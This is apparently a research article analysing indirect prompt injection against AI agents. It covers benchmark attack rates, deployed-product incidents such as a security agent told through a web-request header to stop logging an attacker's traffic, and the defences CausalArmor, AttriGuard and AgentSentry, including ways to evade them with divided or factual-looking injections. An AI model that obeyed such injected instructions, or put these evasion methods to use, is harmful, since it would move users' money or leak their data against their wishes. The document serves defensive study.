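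*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 per cent. The rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition tested whether an attack could both cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's closing message. A payment to Mallory that the assistant reported in that message would meet only the first condition.

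Gray Swan also has a benchmark of attacks selected from its arena. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, averaged over scenarios. The middle column shows Anthropic's July results, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the last column shows OpenAI's results from September.

| Model | Anthropic's results | OpenAI's results |
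|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

Figures are reasonably comparable within a column but not across columns, as the two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the rounds held up to April 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection or a different version of Sol. OpenAI also says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in one column, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in the other, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra. A proper comparison would require testing both on the same attacks with the same safeguards.

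Anthropic has since released several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document, but is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Haiku 5.5 did less well than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) attributes most of Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability to tasks in which it operates a graphical interface.

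Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was also more vulnerable through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against it in a coding environment failed, while a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Quoting only the coding result would give a very misleading impression of how vulnerable an assistant is when it uses a bank's website.

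Safeguards outside the model can change a rate just as much. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat. The first figure is the better guide to the model, and the second to the product. A developer who builds an agent on the bare model may not get the same safeguards, so the lower rate may not apply to that agent.

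The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but the true rate could still be 1 or 2 per cent. If the 129 scenarios are a random sample and a share q of all such scenarios is vulnerable, the chance of finding no vulnerable ones is (1 − q)¹²⁹, which stays above 5 per cent until q reaches about 2.3 per cent. The test also provides no evidence about attacks unlike those Anthropic tried.

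OpenAI's own tests illustrate why the choice of attack matters. The company uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and to evaluate them internally. In the internal evaluations, the share of indirect injections that Astra resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the attacks' success rate fell roughly eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's attacks, the difference was smaller, with Astra's rate at about a third of Sol's. The two tests allowed different numbers of attempts, which may explain part of the gap, but a model is also likely to do best against the kind of attacker it trained with.

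The Gray Swan results may have a milder form of the same problem. The organisers of the public competition gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a model trained on those attacks could do better on a benchmark of similar ones than against a new kind of attack.

### From one attempt to many

Mallory doesn't have to stop after one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

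P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14 per cent over 15 attempts and 63 per cent over 100. A rate may therefore be unacceptable for an assistant that reads thousands of emails, even if it sounds negligible for one email.

The independence assumption is that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. The published results allow a rough check of this. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Its figures for Opus 4.6 are for a graphical interface without safeguards.

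| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, and by more as the number of attempts grows, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and Mallory's attack works half the time on one of them and never on the other nine. The average success rate per attempt is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts a 40 per cent success rate after ten attempts. But after ten attempts on each task, she will almost certainly have succeeded on the vulnerable one and on none of the others, so the actual rate is about 10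 per cent. Mallory gains little by repeating an attack on a task that resists it, but she needs only a few attempts to find out whether a task is vulnerable.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often. A study by He and colleagues distinguishes a static attack, written in advance, from an iterative one, in which the attacker watches how the agent responds and rewrites the text. After the researchers hardened two small models against injections, static attacks succeeded on average less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Iterative attackers, with about 250 tries per task, succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them before the hardening, so comparing the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. The iterative rate is still more relevant for a target that an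 attacker can probe repeatedly.

Mallory can also send the same email to many users. If she sends it to n users and each assistant obeys with probability p, she can expect to hijack n × p assistants, whether or not the attempts are independent. With 10,000 users and p = 0.2 per cent, that is 20 assistants. But the 0.2 per cent is Opus 5's average over a whole set of attacks, and Mallory would presumably pick a better-than-average one. Participants in the public competition found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several families of models.

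Counting successful attacks can also exaggerate how much a tester has discovered. A study by He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and RL-Hammer on only 33.39 per cent. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each attacker's successes and tested both copies with new attacks. The copy trained on PISmith's successes did worse: the strongest new attack hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this to both attackers repeatedly rewording a few tricks. A developer who advertises that an agent has faced thousands of successful attacks may therefore have tested it against only a handful of different ones.

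### Why one model has several rates

Claude Opus 5 appears in enough tests to show how far the rate depends on the method:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser scenarios | Hidden instructions in web content | 0% of 129 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | Selected attacks from public competitions | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | The same | 2.0% |
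| AgentDojo, up to 3 attempts (Gong and colleagues) | The benchmark's original goals | 1.5% |
| AgentDojo, up to 3 attempts (Gong and colleagues) | Small errors close to the user's request | 7.5% |
| AgentDojo office tasks (Edelman and colleagues) | Text that imitates the user's message and its tags | 29.7% |

These figures are all valid, but they measure different things. The last and most alarming comes from a test in which the attacker could insert characters that a product might filter out. The 7.5 per cent figure includes changes that would gain a thief nothing. The Gray Swan figures cover harmful outcomes such as unauthorised payments, so they are a better guide to whether Mallory could get 400 euros out of a finished product.

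Attack success rates for the same model can differ between tests, even when one company runs them. In Gray Swan's public competition, 0.5 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 4.7 per cent for a single attempt on the company's benchmark. The benchmark rate is higher because the benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan rated very strong, while the competition rate includes every failed experiment by every participant.

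A change in an attack success rate is good evidence of progress only when the attacks, the number of attempts, the safeguards and the definition of success all stay the same. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol come close to meeting that standard, and both show a large improvement within a few months. The difference between Opus 4.8's 31.5 per cent in a browser without safeguards and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent on the Gray Swan benchmark does not measure progress.

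### Attacks on deployed products

Benchmarks don't measure how often anyone attacks a real user's agent. The evidence for that consists of separate incidents, many of them demonstrations by researchers.

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot that became public in 2025, was an early case of an injection that worked against a widely used product. François Deruty, operations director of the security company Sekoia, thinks defences have adapted since then but that the principle still holds (*Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Clubic, 2026). Demonstrations have continued. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, and an agent's stored memory.

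EchoLeak and the July attacks show that products had exploitable weaknesses. They don't show that criminals used them.

The clearest account of criminal use comes from Adrien Merveille, technical director for France at the security company Check Point, in Clubic. A company had AI agents checking its security logs for signs of an attack. Web requests carry headers, technical labels that sometimes accept free text, and the attackers used one to tell an agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent obeyed, so it missed the attack. A later hidden message got it to resume normal work.

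If the account is accurate, the attackers not only planted false evidence but also got the agent to carry out an instruction that worked against its assignment. The agent also returned to normal afterwards, which would make the takeover hard to spot. But Merveille told the story second-hand, without naming the company or giving a date, and he works for a firm that sells protection against such attacks. Although the report is credible as an example of what can happen, it is weak evidence of how often agents are taken over.

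*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. Their work on these tools is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that any thefts have succeeded. Criminals seem to have made less use of memory poisoning. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, told IT Pro that researchers are still its main users (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

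Counts of malicious tools don't measure how often agents are taken over either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of the MCP servers and 26 per cent of the agent skills that it had flagged. These are percentages of the flagged components, not of all servers and skills. A poisoned skill also has no effect until an agent loads it and follows its instructions.

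Calculating a takeover rate from incidents would require counting all the hostile texts that deployed agents read, including those they ignored. A public bug bounty that Gray Swan is running with several developers comes closer to real conditions than a benchmark does, because participants attack production agents, meaning the model together with the software that customers use around it. Participants have three weeks to win prizes for hijacking these agents, but the results will still depend on how hard they try.

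## Can we measure which text is driving an agent's action?

A bank record can show that the agent paid Mallory, but not whether her email was the reason. One way to find out is to delete the email from the agent's context and see whether the agent would still pay her. Three defences described in 2026 run versions of this test while the agent is working, so that software can intervene before any money is sent.

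In normal work, the user's request should be the main support for an agent's important actions. The test's criterion for takeover is that a piece of untrusted content becomes the main support instead. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this change a "dominance shift".

### Leaving out one part at a time

CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, meaning those that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as sending money. When the agent proposes one, the software separates the context into the user's request, each tool result, and a trusted remainder that includes the operator's rules and the tool descriptions. It then measures how much the user's request and each tool result contribute to the proposed action. If X is the request or one of the tool results, Y the action and C the full context, the score is

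Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

P(Y | C) is the probability that the model outputs exactly the action Y given C, and the logarithm is natural. A score of zero means X made no difference, and a high score means the action would have been much less likely without X.

Every token in an action adds to its log-probability, so long actions tend to produce large scores. CausalArmor corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens in the action, |Y|:

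Δ̄_X(Y) = Δ_X(Y) / |Y|

With U for the user's request, the software flags a tool result S if

Δ̄_S(Y) > Δ̄_U(Y) − τ

The margin τ sets how strict the test is. At the default of zero, the software flags any tool result that influenced the action more than the user's request did. A higher margin flags more results, and a negative one flags only those that influenced the action much more than the request did. When the software flags a result, another model removes any instructions from it, the software hides the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses its action again.

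Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so CausalArmor has a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, process the same contexts and score the agent's action. The score therefore measures which text would have driven Gemma, which may not be the text that drove the agent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks on an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro when the substitute model had more than 12 billion parameters, so the substitution seems to work for ordinary injections.

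### Two payments

Two invented payments, each a ten-token action, show what the test can and can't distinguish. In the first, Mallory tells the assistant in an email to pay her. In the second, the user asks the assistant to pay Alice, and the assistant looks up her account number in the bank's list of contacts.

| | Payment to Mallory | Payment to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with everything present | −2 | −1 |
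| Without the user's request | −2.1 | −7 |
| Without the email or lookup | −12 | −13 |
| User's influence per token | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Influence of the email or lookup per token | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Deleting the user's request barely changes the probability of the payment to Mallory, but deleting the email reduces it from about 14 per cent to about 6 in a million. The email scores (−2 + 12) / 10 = 1.0 and the user's request scores (−2 + 2.1) / 10 = 0.01, so the software correctly flags the email.

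The software also flags the lookup in the second case, because 1.2 is greater than 0.6. But the user asked for this payment, and the money goes to the right person. The lookup dominates only because the assistant can't guess an account number.

A margin of −0.8 would separate these two cases, since the email leads the user's request by 0.99 and the lookup leads by only 0.6. That margin wouldn't help if Mallory's email changed the account number in Alice's payment. The user's request would strongly support making a transfer and the email would supply the number, so the scores could be the same as for the legitimate lookup.

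### How well CausalArmor works

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three models from 2025 and three styles of injected text. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 2.3 and 32.5 per cent of the time. With CausalArmor, the rate was never above 0.62 per cent, and runs without an attack took only 22 to 30 per cent longer. The effect on task completion varied between models. Without an attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed 86.6 per cent of its tasks with the defence and 92.8 per cent without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed slightly more with it.

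CausalArmor also reports results on DoomArena, a harder test in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product catalogue to fit it. The defence lowered the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9 to 3.7 per cent. The attacker adapted to the conversation but not to CausalArmor's own test, which would have been a more demanding challenge.

### What the probability bound assumes

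Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. For a run of T steps with m possible malicious actions,

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × m × e^−(β + γ)

With ten steps and three malicious actions, the limit is 20 per cent if β + γ is 5, and 0.14 per cent if β + γ is 10. The limit depends heavily on the size of β and γ, each of which represents an assumption.

β concerns the agent's own preferences. If someone deleted the flagged text completely, the log-probability of the correct action would have to exceed that of every malicious action by at least β. Kim and colleagues support this by pointing out that good models finish most tasks when there is no attack. That is evidence about average behaviour, while β is the smallest gap at any step and for any malicious action. The assumption is also doubtful for payments like Alice's. Without the lookup, the assistant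 no longer knows her account number, and a payment to her is about as improbable as one to Mallory.

γ concerns the cleaning. The cleaned text must raise the log-probability of the correct action by at least γ more than it raises that of any malicious one. A cleaned lookup that still contains Alice's account number would do this easily. As evidence, Kim and colleagues compare scores before and after cleaning on AgentDojo. The injected text lost most of its influence, and the user's request became dominant again. They acknowledge that this doesn't estimate γ for every malicious action. The assumption can't hold at all when the test misses an injection, because the software then cleans nothing.

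Together, the two assumptions mean that the agent strongly prefers the correct action once the software has finished cleaning. An agent with that preference will rarely choose a malicious action, but the preference is hard to establish. The count m is also a problem. Kim and colleagues describe it as the number of malicious tools, yet paying Alice and paying Mallory use the same tool with different arguments. Counting every harmful set of arguments would make m, and therefore the bound, much larger. The measured attack rates are better evidence for CausalArmor than the bound is.

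### Weakening the commands instead of deleting the text

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any commands, which is why CausalArmor flags Alice's lookup. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to remove only the commanding force. They define the control effect of outside text on a tool call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the call in the real context, and p₀(c) is its probability in an imagined context where outside text still informs the agent but can't steer it. Nobody can construct that context exactly, so AttriGuard approximates it:

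1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results the agent has read. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences, and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing is necessary for another.
3. The software replays the step. It keeps the agent's earlier actions word for word, replaces the tool results with the rewritten ones, and asks the same model for its next call.
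4. If the replay produces the same call, the software runs it. If the replay uses the same tool with different arguments, a judging model decides whether the original call fits the user's request. If the replay doesn't use that tool, the software blocks the call.

The agent should still pay Alice, because the rewritten lookup gives her account number, but it should no longer pay Mallory, because the rewritten email only reports that somebody wants money. The earlier actions need to stay fixed because two runs of the same agent can differ for harmless reasons, and those differences would look like the effect of an attack.

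None of the four standard attacks that He et al. tried on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard, with any of four models. They first removed 62 of the 944 attack cases, either because the attacker only wanted to change the agent's written answer or because the user had let outside text decide what the agent should do. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can give the agent work. The defence roughly tripled the time per task, and with Llama-3.3-70B the agent completed about a fifth fewer travel tasks, apparently because that model's replays varied on long tasks.

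He and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on 61 cases, in which the attacker knew how AttriGuard worked and had 200 tries at each. It succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8 per cent with Llama. Allowing 500 tries on Gemini didn't raise the rate. Under the same conditions, the attack success rate against MELON, an earlier defence that also replays the agent, rose from zero to 82 per cent. Few defences have such good results against an informed attacker, though the sample is small and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

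### Finding the moment of takeover

CausalArmor and AttriGuard judge one proposed action at a time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, also try to find when in a run the attacker took over. AgentSentry pauses after each tool result, before the agent acts on it, and replays the next step under four conditions:

| Instruction given to the agent | Tool result as received | Tool result with suspected commands removed |
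|---|---|---|
| The user's request | What the agent is about to do | What it would do without the commands |
| A fixed question about whether the text is trying to control the agent | What the text is trying to make it do | Whether that attempt disappears |

AgentSentry reports a takeover if removing the commands makes both the agent's next action and the attempt at control disappear. It also raises an alarm if influence over the agent has shifted from the user towards outside text over the last three tool results, or if the agent starts to carry out a command from an earlier result.

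In one AgentDojo run, a user asked an agent to add a lunch to the calendar. An existing calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. AgentSentry detected the attempt at control at the first tool result, but the agent then looked up a contact and created the event, and in tests it still chose both actions with the commands removed. At the third result, the agent was about to open the unread email. It didn't choose that action with the commands removed, so AgentSentry dated the takeover to this point. AgentSentry then removed the commands from the run, and the agent finished the user's task.

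This two-step delay was unusual. Across AgentDojo, AgentSentry placed most takeovers at the first contaminated tool result or immediately after it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an investigator should usually start with the last thing the agent read before its plan changed. But AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short and its attacks are written to trigger immediate action, so the pattern may not apply to instructions designed to take effect later.

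Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 949 attempts on each of three models, though the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent. AgentSentry intervened in 2 to 5 per cent of harmless tasks and roughly doubled their running time. Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, are now very old.

The same study tested the two other defences and got worse results than their developers had. Attacks succeeded 12 to 13 per cent of the time against CausalArmor and 1.5 to 7.3 per cent against AttriGuard. CausalArmor intervened in 45 to 66 per cent of harmless tasks, and AttriGuard in 21 to 26 per cent. Researchers have less reason to tune rival systems carefully than their own. The study also used different models and may have included attacks of the kind that He and colleagues had set aside. Even so, the gap is a reason not to rely on any of the three sets of figures until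 an independent team has reproduced them.

### The same payment from two sources

Alice's lookup raises the question of how strongly these scores react to ordinary, authorised tool use. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues measured this in *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026), using 24 matched cases. Six involved bank transfers, and the rest involved sending emails or adding people to a Slack workspace or calendar events.

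Each case had two authorised versions. In one, the user's request contained a necessary value, such as Alice's account number, while in the other, a legitimate tool returned it. The user's permission, the exact action and its intended effect were the same in both. A third version used the same tool for an unauthorised action, such as a transfer to Mallory.

Kim and colleagues' code wasn't available for the part the audit examined, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt the leave-one-out score from the published description. Their score is the user's influence minus the influence of outside text, so the lower the score, the more it suggests an attack. They computed it with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

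| Average change in score | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action is unauthorised instead of authorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

Moving the value to a tool, which is a harmless change, lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models. Making the action unauthorised also lowered the average score, so the score does contain information about attacks, but the harmless change had about twice the effect. The harmless change moved the score farther in 23 of the 24 cases for Llama, but in only 14 for Gemma.

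The harmless change affects the score so much because the score is the difference between the user's influence and the tool's. Moving the account number from the request to a lookup lowers the user's influence and raises the tool's, and both changes push the score in the same direction. With Llama, the user's influence fell by 0.43 and the tool's rose by 0.75, a combined shift of 1.18. In the unauthorised version, the agent was already relying on a tool for the value, so less influence shifted from the user to the tool. The score correctly measures where information came from, but it doesn't measure whether the user permitted the payment.

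Adjusting the margin couldn't make the scores reliably separate authorised from unauthorised actions. At the default margin of zero, the Llama score flagged 62.5 per cent of authorised actions and 75 per cent of unauthorised ones. A margin that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25 per cent of unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5 per cent with Gemma.

Agents also need lookups of this kind in ordinary tasks. In 25 benchmark tasks with no attack, the user's text was the dominant influence in 75 per cent of important decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 17 per cent when the agent had to find it. The sample is small, but the result contradicts the idea that the user's request normally dominates.

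A false alarm may still do little harm in CausalArmor, because the software cleans the lookup instead of blocking the payment, and a good cleaning model leaves the account number in place. When Ahad and colleagues ran their reconstruction on 26 harmless decisions, it raised an alarm at 18 of them, and each cleaning took about 2.4 seconds on average. They don't claim that the tasks failed as a result. Their reconstruction is also only an approximation of the original. In a separate check it let through 3.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for Kim and colleagues' version with the same agent model. The audit is strong evidence that the score doesn't measure permission, but weaker evidence against CausalArmor itself.

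### How AttriGuard fared in the audit

Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| The replay produced the same call, so it passed automatically | 29.2% | 57.5% |
| The call went to the judging model | 70.4% | 42.1% |
| The judging model blocked it, once it got there | 66.3% | 85.1% |
| Blocked overall | 47.1% | 36.3% |

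AttriGuard blocked a larger share of the authorised actions, but with only 24 underlying cases the difference could be due to chance. The judging model was stricter with unauthorised calls, as it should be, but most of those calls never reached it. When the replay repeated an unauthorised call exactly, AttriGuard treated the repeat as evidence that the user's request supported the call. The audit doesn't establish why the replay repeated these calls so often.

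The overall block rate was a poor guide to what happened in complete runs. Agents also worked through 14 ordinary tasks, five times each, with outside text that contradicted the user. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3 per cent of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9 per cent with it. The agents kept to the user's authorised action in 54.3 per cent of runs without the defence and 67.1 per cent with it, though that difference could be due to chance. Much depended on what the agent did after a block. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and after 12 of them the agent went back and did what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user never got the authorised result after any of them.

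These runs also exposed a fault in the version of AttriGuard the researchers used. After certain blocks, the software skipped its check on the next set of tool calls, and 18 of 168 privileged calls went through unexamined. Fifteen did what the user had authorised, and two produced the unauthorised outcome. A small change to the code restored the check.

### Goals that are in no passage

If Mallory trained her goal into the model's weights, the text the agent reads may not contain it. For example, if the model favours her account in every payment, removing the invoice, the lookup or any other tool result would barely change the probability of paying her, so all of their scores would be close to zero.

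When a trigger causes the payment, the test's result depends on where the trigger appears. If it is in an invoice, deleting the invoice lowers the probability of the payment, and CausalArmor may flag the invoice. The cleaning model would then look for instructions, find an ordinary phrase and probably leave it there. The result is worse if the user happens to type the trigger, because the user's own request then has the greatest influence on the payment to Mallory, and a test based on dominance would allow the payment.

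AttriGuard has a similar difficulty because its replay uses the same corrupted model. If the trigger survives the rewriting, the replay will probably propose the same payment, and the exact match will let it through. CausalArmor may have an advantage because its stand-in has different weights. A clean copy of Gemma should assign a very low probability to a payment to Mallory, even given the whole context, and the mismatch with the agent's proposed action could serve as a warning. CausalArmor doesn't use this signal because it only compares the parts of the context with one another.

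None of the three defences is claimed to handle this case. He and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the model's weights, and Zhang and colleagues consider only attacks that arrive through outside content. Evidence from inside the model might help, but investigators would have to use it to identify a trained preference without a suspicious passage to start from.

CausalArmor scores only the user's request and the tool results, so it doesn't test text in the trusted part of the context, such as a poisoned tool description or a false memory that the software has loaded into the system instructions. An operator could extend the test to these passages by treating them as untrusted, but CausalArmor would then have to score more passages at every step.

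### Influence divided among many passages

Mallory can also hide from a leave-one-out test by repeating herself. Suppose five documents in the user's mailbox each contain the same false rule about supplier payments, and the assistant proposes a ten-token payment to her. The log-probabilities might be:

| What the software leaves out | Log-probability | Influence per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | – |
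| Any one of the five documents | −2.3 | 0.03 |
| The user's request | −3 | 0.1 |
| All five documents | −12 | 1.0 |

Each document seems almost irrelevant when removed alone, because the other four still contain the rule. The user's request scores higher than any of them, so the test does not flag the attack. Only removing all five together shows that Mallory's text is responsible.

Testing every group of passages quickly becomes impossible, because twenty tool results form more than a million groups and each needs its own calculation. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions could estimate the influence of groups from a sample. They also argue that the problem is smaller than it looks, because even an attack spread over several steps usually needs one decisive sentence that turns the background into an instruction. They found such a sentence in AgentDojo's multi-step attacks. But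 those attacks weren't designed to divide their influence evenly, so they are weak evidence about attackers who try to do that.

Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness further with 96 longer tasks, in which the attacker's text waited for a later step, passed through stored memory or was spread over several sources. Attacks succeeded in 37 tasks with CausalArmor, 71 with AttriGuard and 11 with AgentSentry. The totals mix the three kinds of attack, so they don't isolate the effect of dividing the text. AttriGuard rewrites all the outside text at once, so an attacker gains little by splitting a command. Its result probably also reflects false facts, such as a wrong address for a recipient, which would survive the rewriting.

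Looking at several steps together helped against one kind of attack. In half of the 96 tasks, the agent sent a message to the right person but first collected information that the user hadn't asked it to share. This couldn't be detected from any single step. AgentSentry tracks how influence changes over successive tool results. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded with that tracking on, and 43 with it off.

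False facts remained a problem for AgentSentry too. In a separate set of 19 attacks built to get around it, the only two that succeeded presented a false recipient as ordinary contact information. A tampered contact list that gives Mallory's account number as Alice's would have the same influence on the payment as an accurate one, and nothing in it would look like a command.

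## When does outside influence become a takeover of the goal?

An investigator can't tell whether Mallory has taken over an agent by measuring influence alone. The investigator also needs to know what the user permitted, what an agent that ignored Mallory's commands would have done, or what this agent would do if circumstances changed. Researchers have based a different criterion on each of these, and the criteria give different answers in some ordinary cases.

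### What the user permitted

Siu, He and colleagues argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) that the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on who authorised it and for what purpose. They divide authorisation into four properties, which *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises in a line each. For the invoice, they come to this:

| Property | What it requires | Question about the invoice |
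|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The agent pursues an authorised objective | Is the assistant still trying to pay Alice? |
| Action alignment | Each action serves that objective | Does this transfer help to pay her? |
| Source authorisation | The agent takes commands only from authenticated sources | Did the user ask for this transfer, or did Mallory's email? |
| Data isolation | Information stays within privilege boundaries | May the recipient see these bank details? |

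Only task alignment directly concerns the goal. An assistant that sends Alice's bank details to the wrong colleague while paying her invoice breaks data isolation, but nobody has changed its goal.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that the four properties should define agent security, because the definition determines which violations a benchmark can detect. The properties are hard to check because Siu and colleagues define them with oracles, which are imagined functions that always correctly answer questions such as which inputs acted as instructions. The paper leaves building good approximations of these oracles to future work, so the framework specifies what an investigator would need to know without giving a way to find it out.

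*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a computer security problem in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Mallory isn't authorized to move the user's money but the assistant is, so she gets the assistant to do it. On this view the violation is the transfer, no matter how cleverly she worded her email. But a deputy can be confused without changing its goal. The forged invoice also gets the assistant to use its authority for Mallory, while it is still trying to pay Alice.

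An unauthorised action isn't enough to show corruption either, since agents also exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) judges a result by a predicate φ, which is true when the result meets the system's design objectives. It counts a failure as a security problem only if an attacker corrupted one of the system's inputs, and otherwise as a safety problem. It also notes that φ depends on who sets the objectives. For the assistant, φ would have to combine the user's request with the operator's rules, so a payment that violated either would fail.

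### When the user lets outside text decide

Authorisation is hard to judge when the user tells the agent to follow instructions written elsewhere. He and colleagues left one such case out of their AttriGuard tests, in which the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Mallory can then add a payment to herself as an ordinary item, without imitating the user or hiding anything.

Most delegation is narrower. In another of their examples, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. Let D be the set of actions that the user has left open to the text:

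D = {email Alice, email Bob}

The page is allowed to determine which of these actions the agent takes. It isn't allowed to make the agent email Carol or delete a message, because those actions are outside D and the user never granted the page that influence. For the to-do list, D contains everything the agent can do within the operator's rules. A payment limit would still bind the agent, so even complete delegation doesn't give Mallory unlimited power.

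This gives a clear, if sometimes uncomfortable, answer in both cases. If Mallory runs the web page and wants Bob to get the email, she can publish the page in French. She gets what she wanted, and the agent does just what the user asked.

It can be hard to decide what D includes. Taken literally, a request to complete the list covers Mallory's item. But the user probably had in mind a list of their own errands, and a human assistant who found "send Mallory 400 euros" on it would ask before paying. On that reading, the payment is outside D. Two careful reviewers could disagree about which reading is right, and data about the agent would not settle it, because the question is what the user meant.

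The instruction "Pay Alice's invoice" is also a small delegation, because it lets the invoice determine the account number. But the user gave that role only to Alice's real invoice, so paying a forged one is unauthorised even when nothing in the agent's context could have revealed the forgery.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

One can compare the agent with a copy of itself that never obeys untrusted content, instead of writing down what the user permits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) does this for leaks of private data. The copy, called the reference agent, follows the same plan under the same safeguards. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

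The traditional standard is stricter. Let s be the user's private data, m the text that Mallory sends, and O(s, m) what she can see of the agent's behaviour. Noninterference requires that

O(s₁, m) = O(s₂, m) for every s₁, s₂ and m

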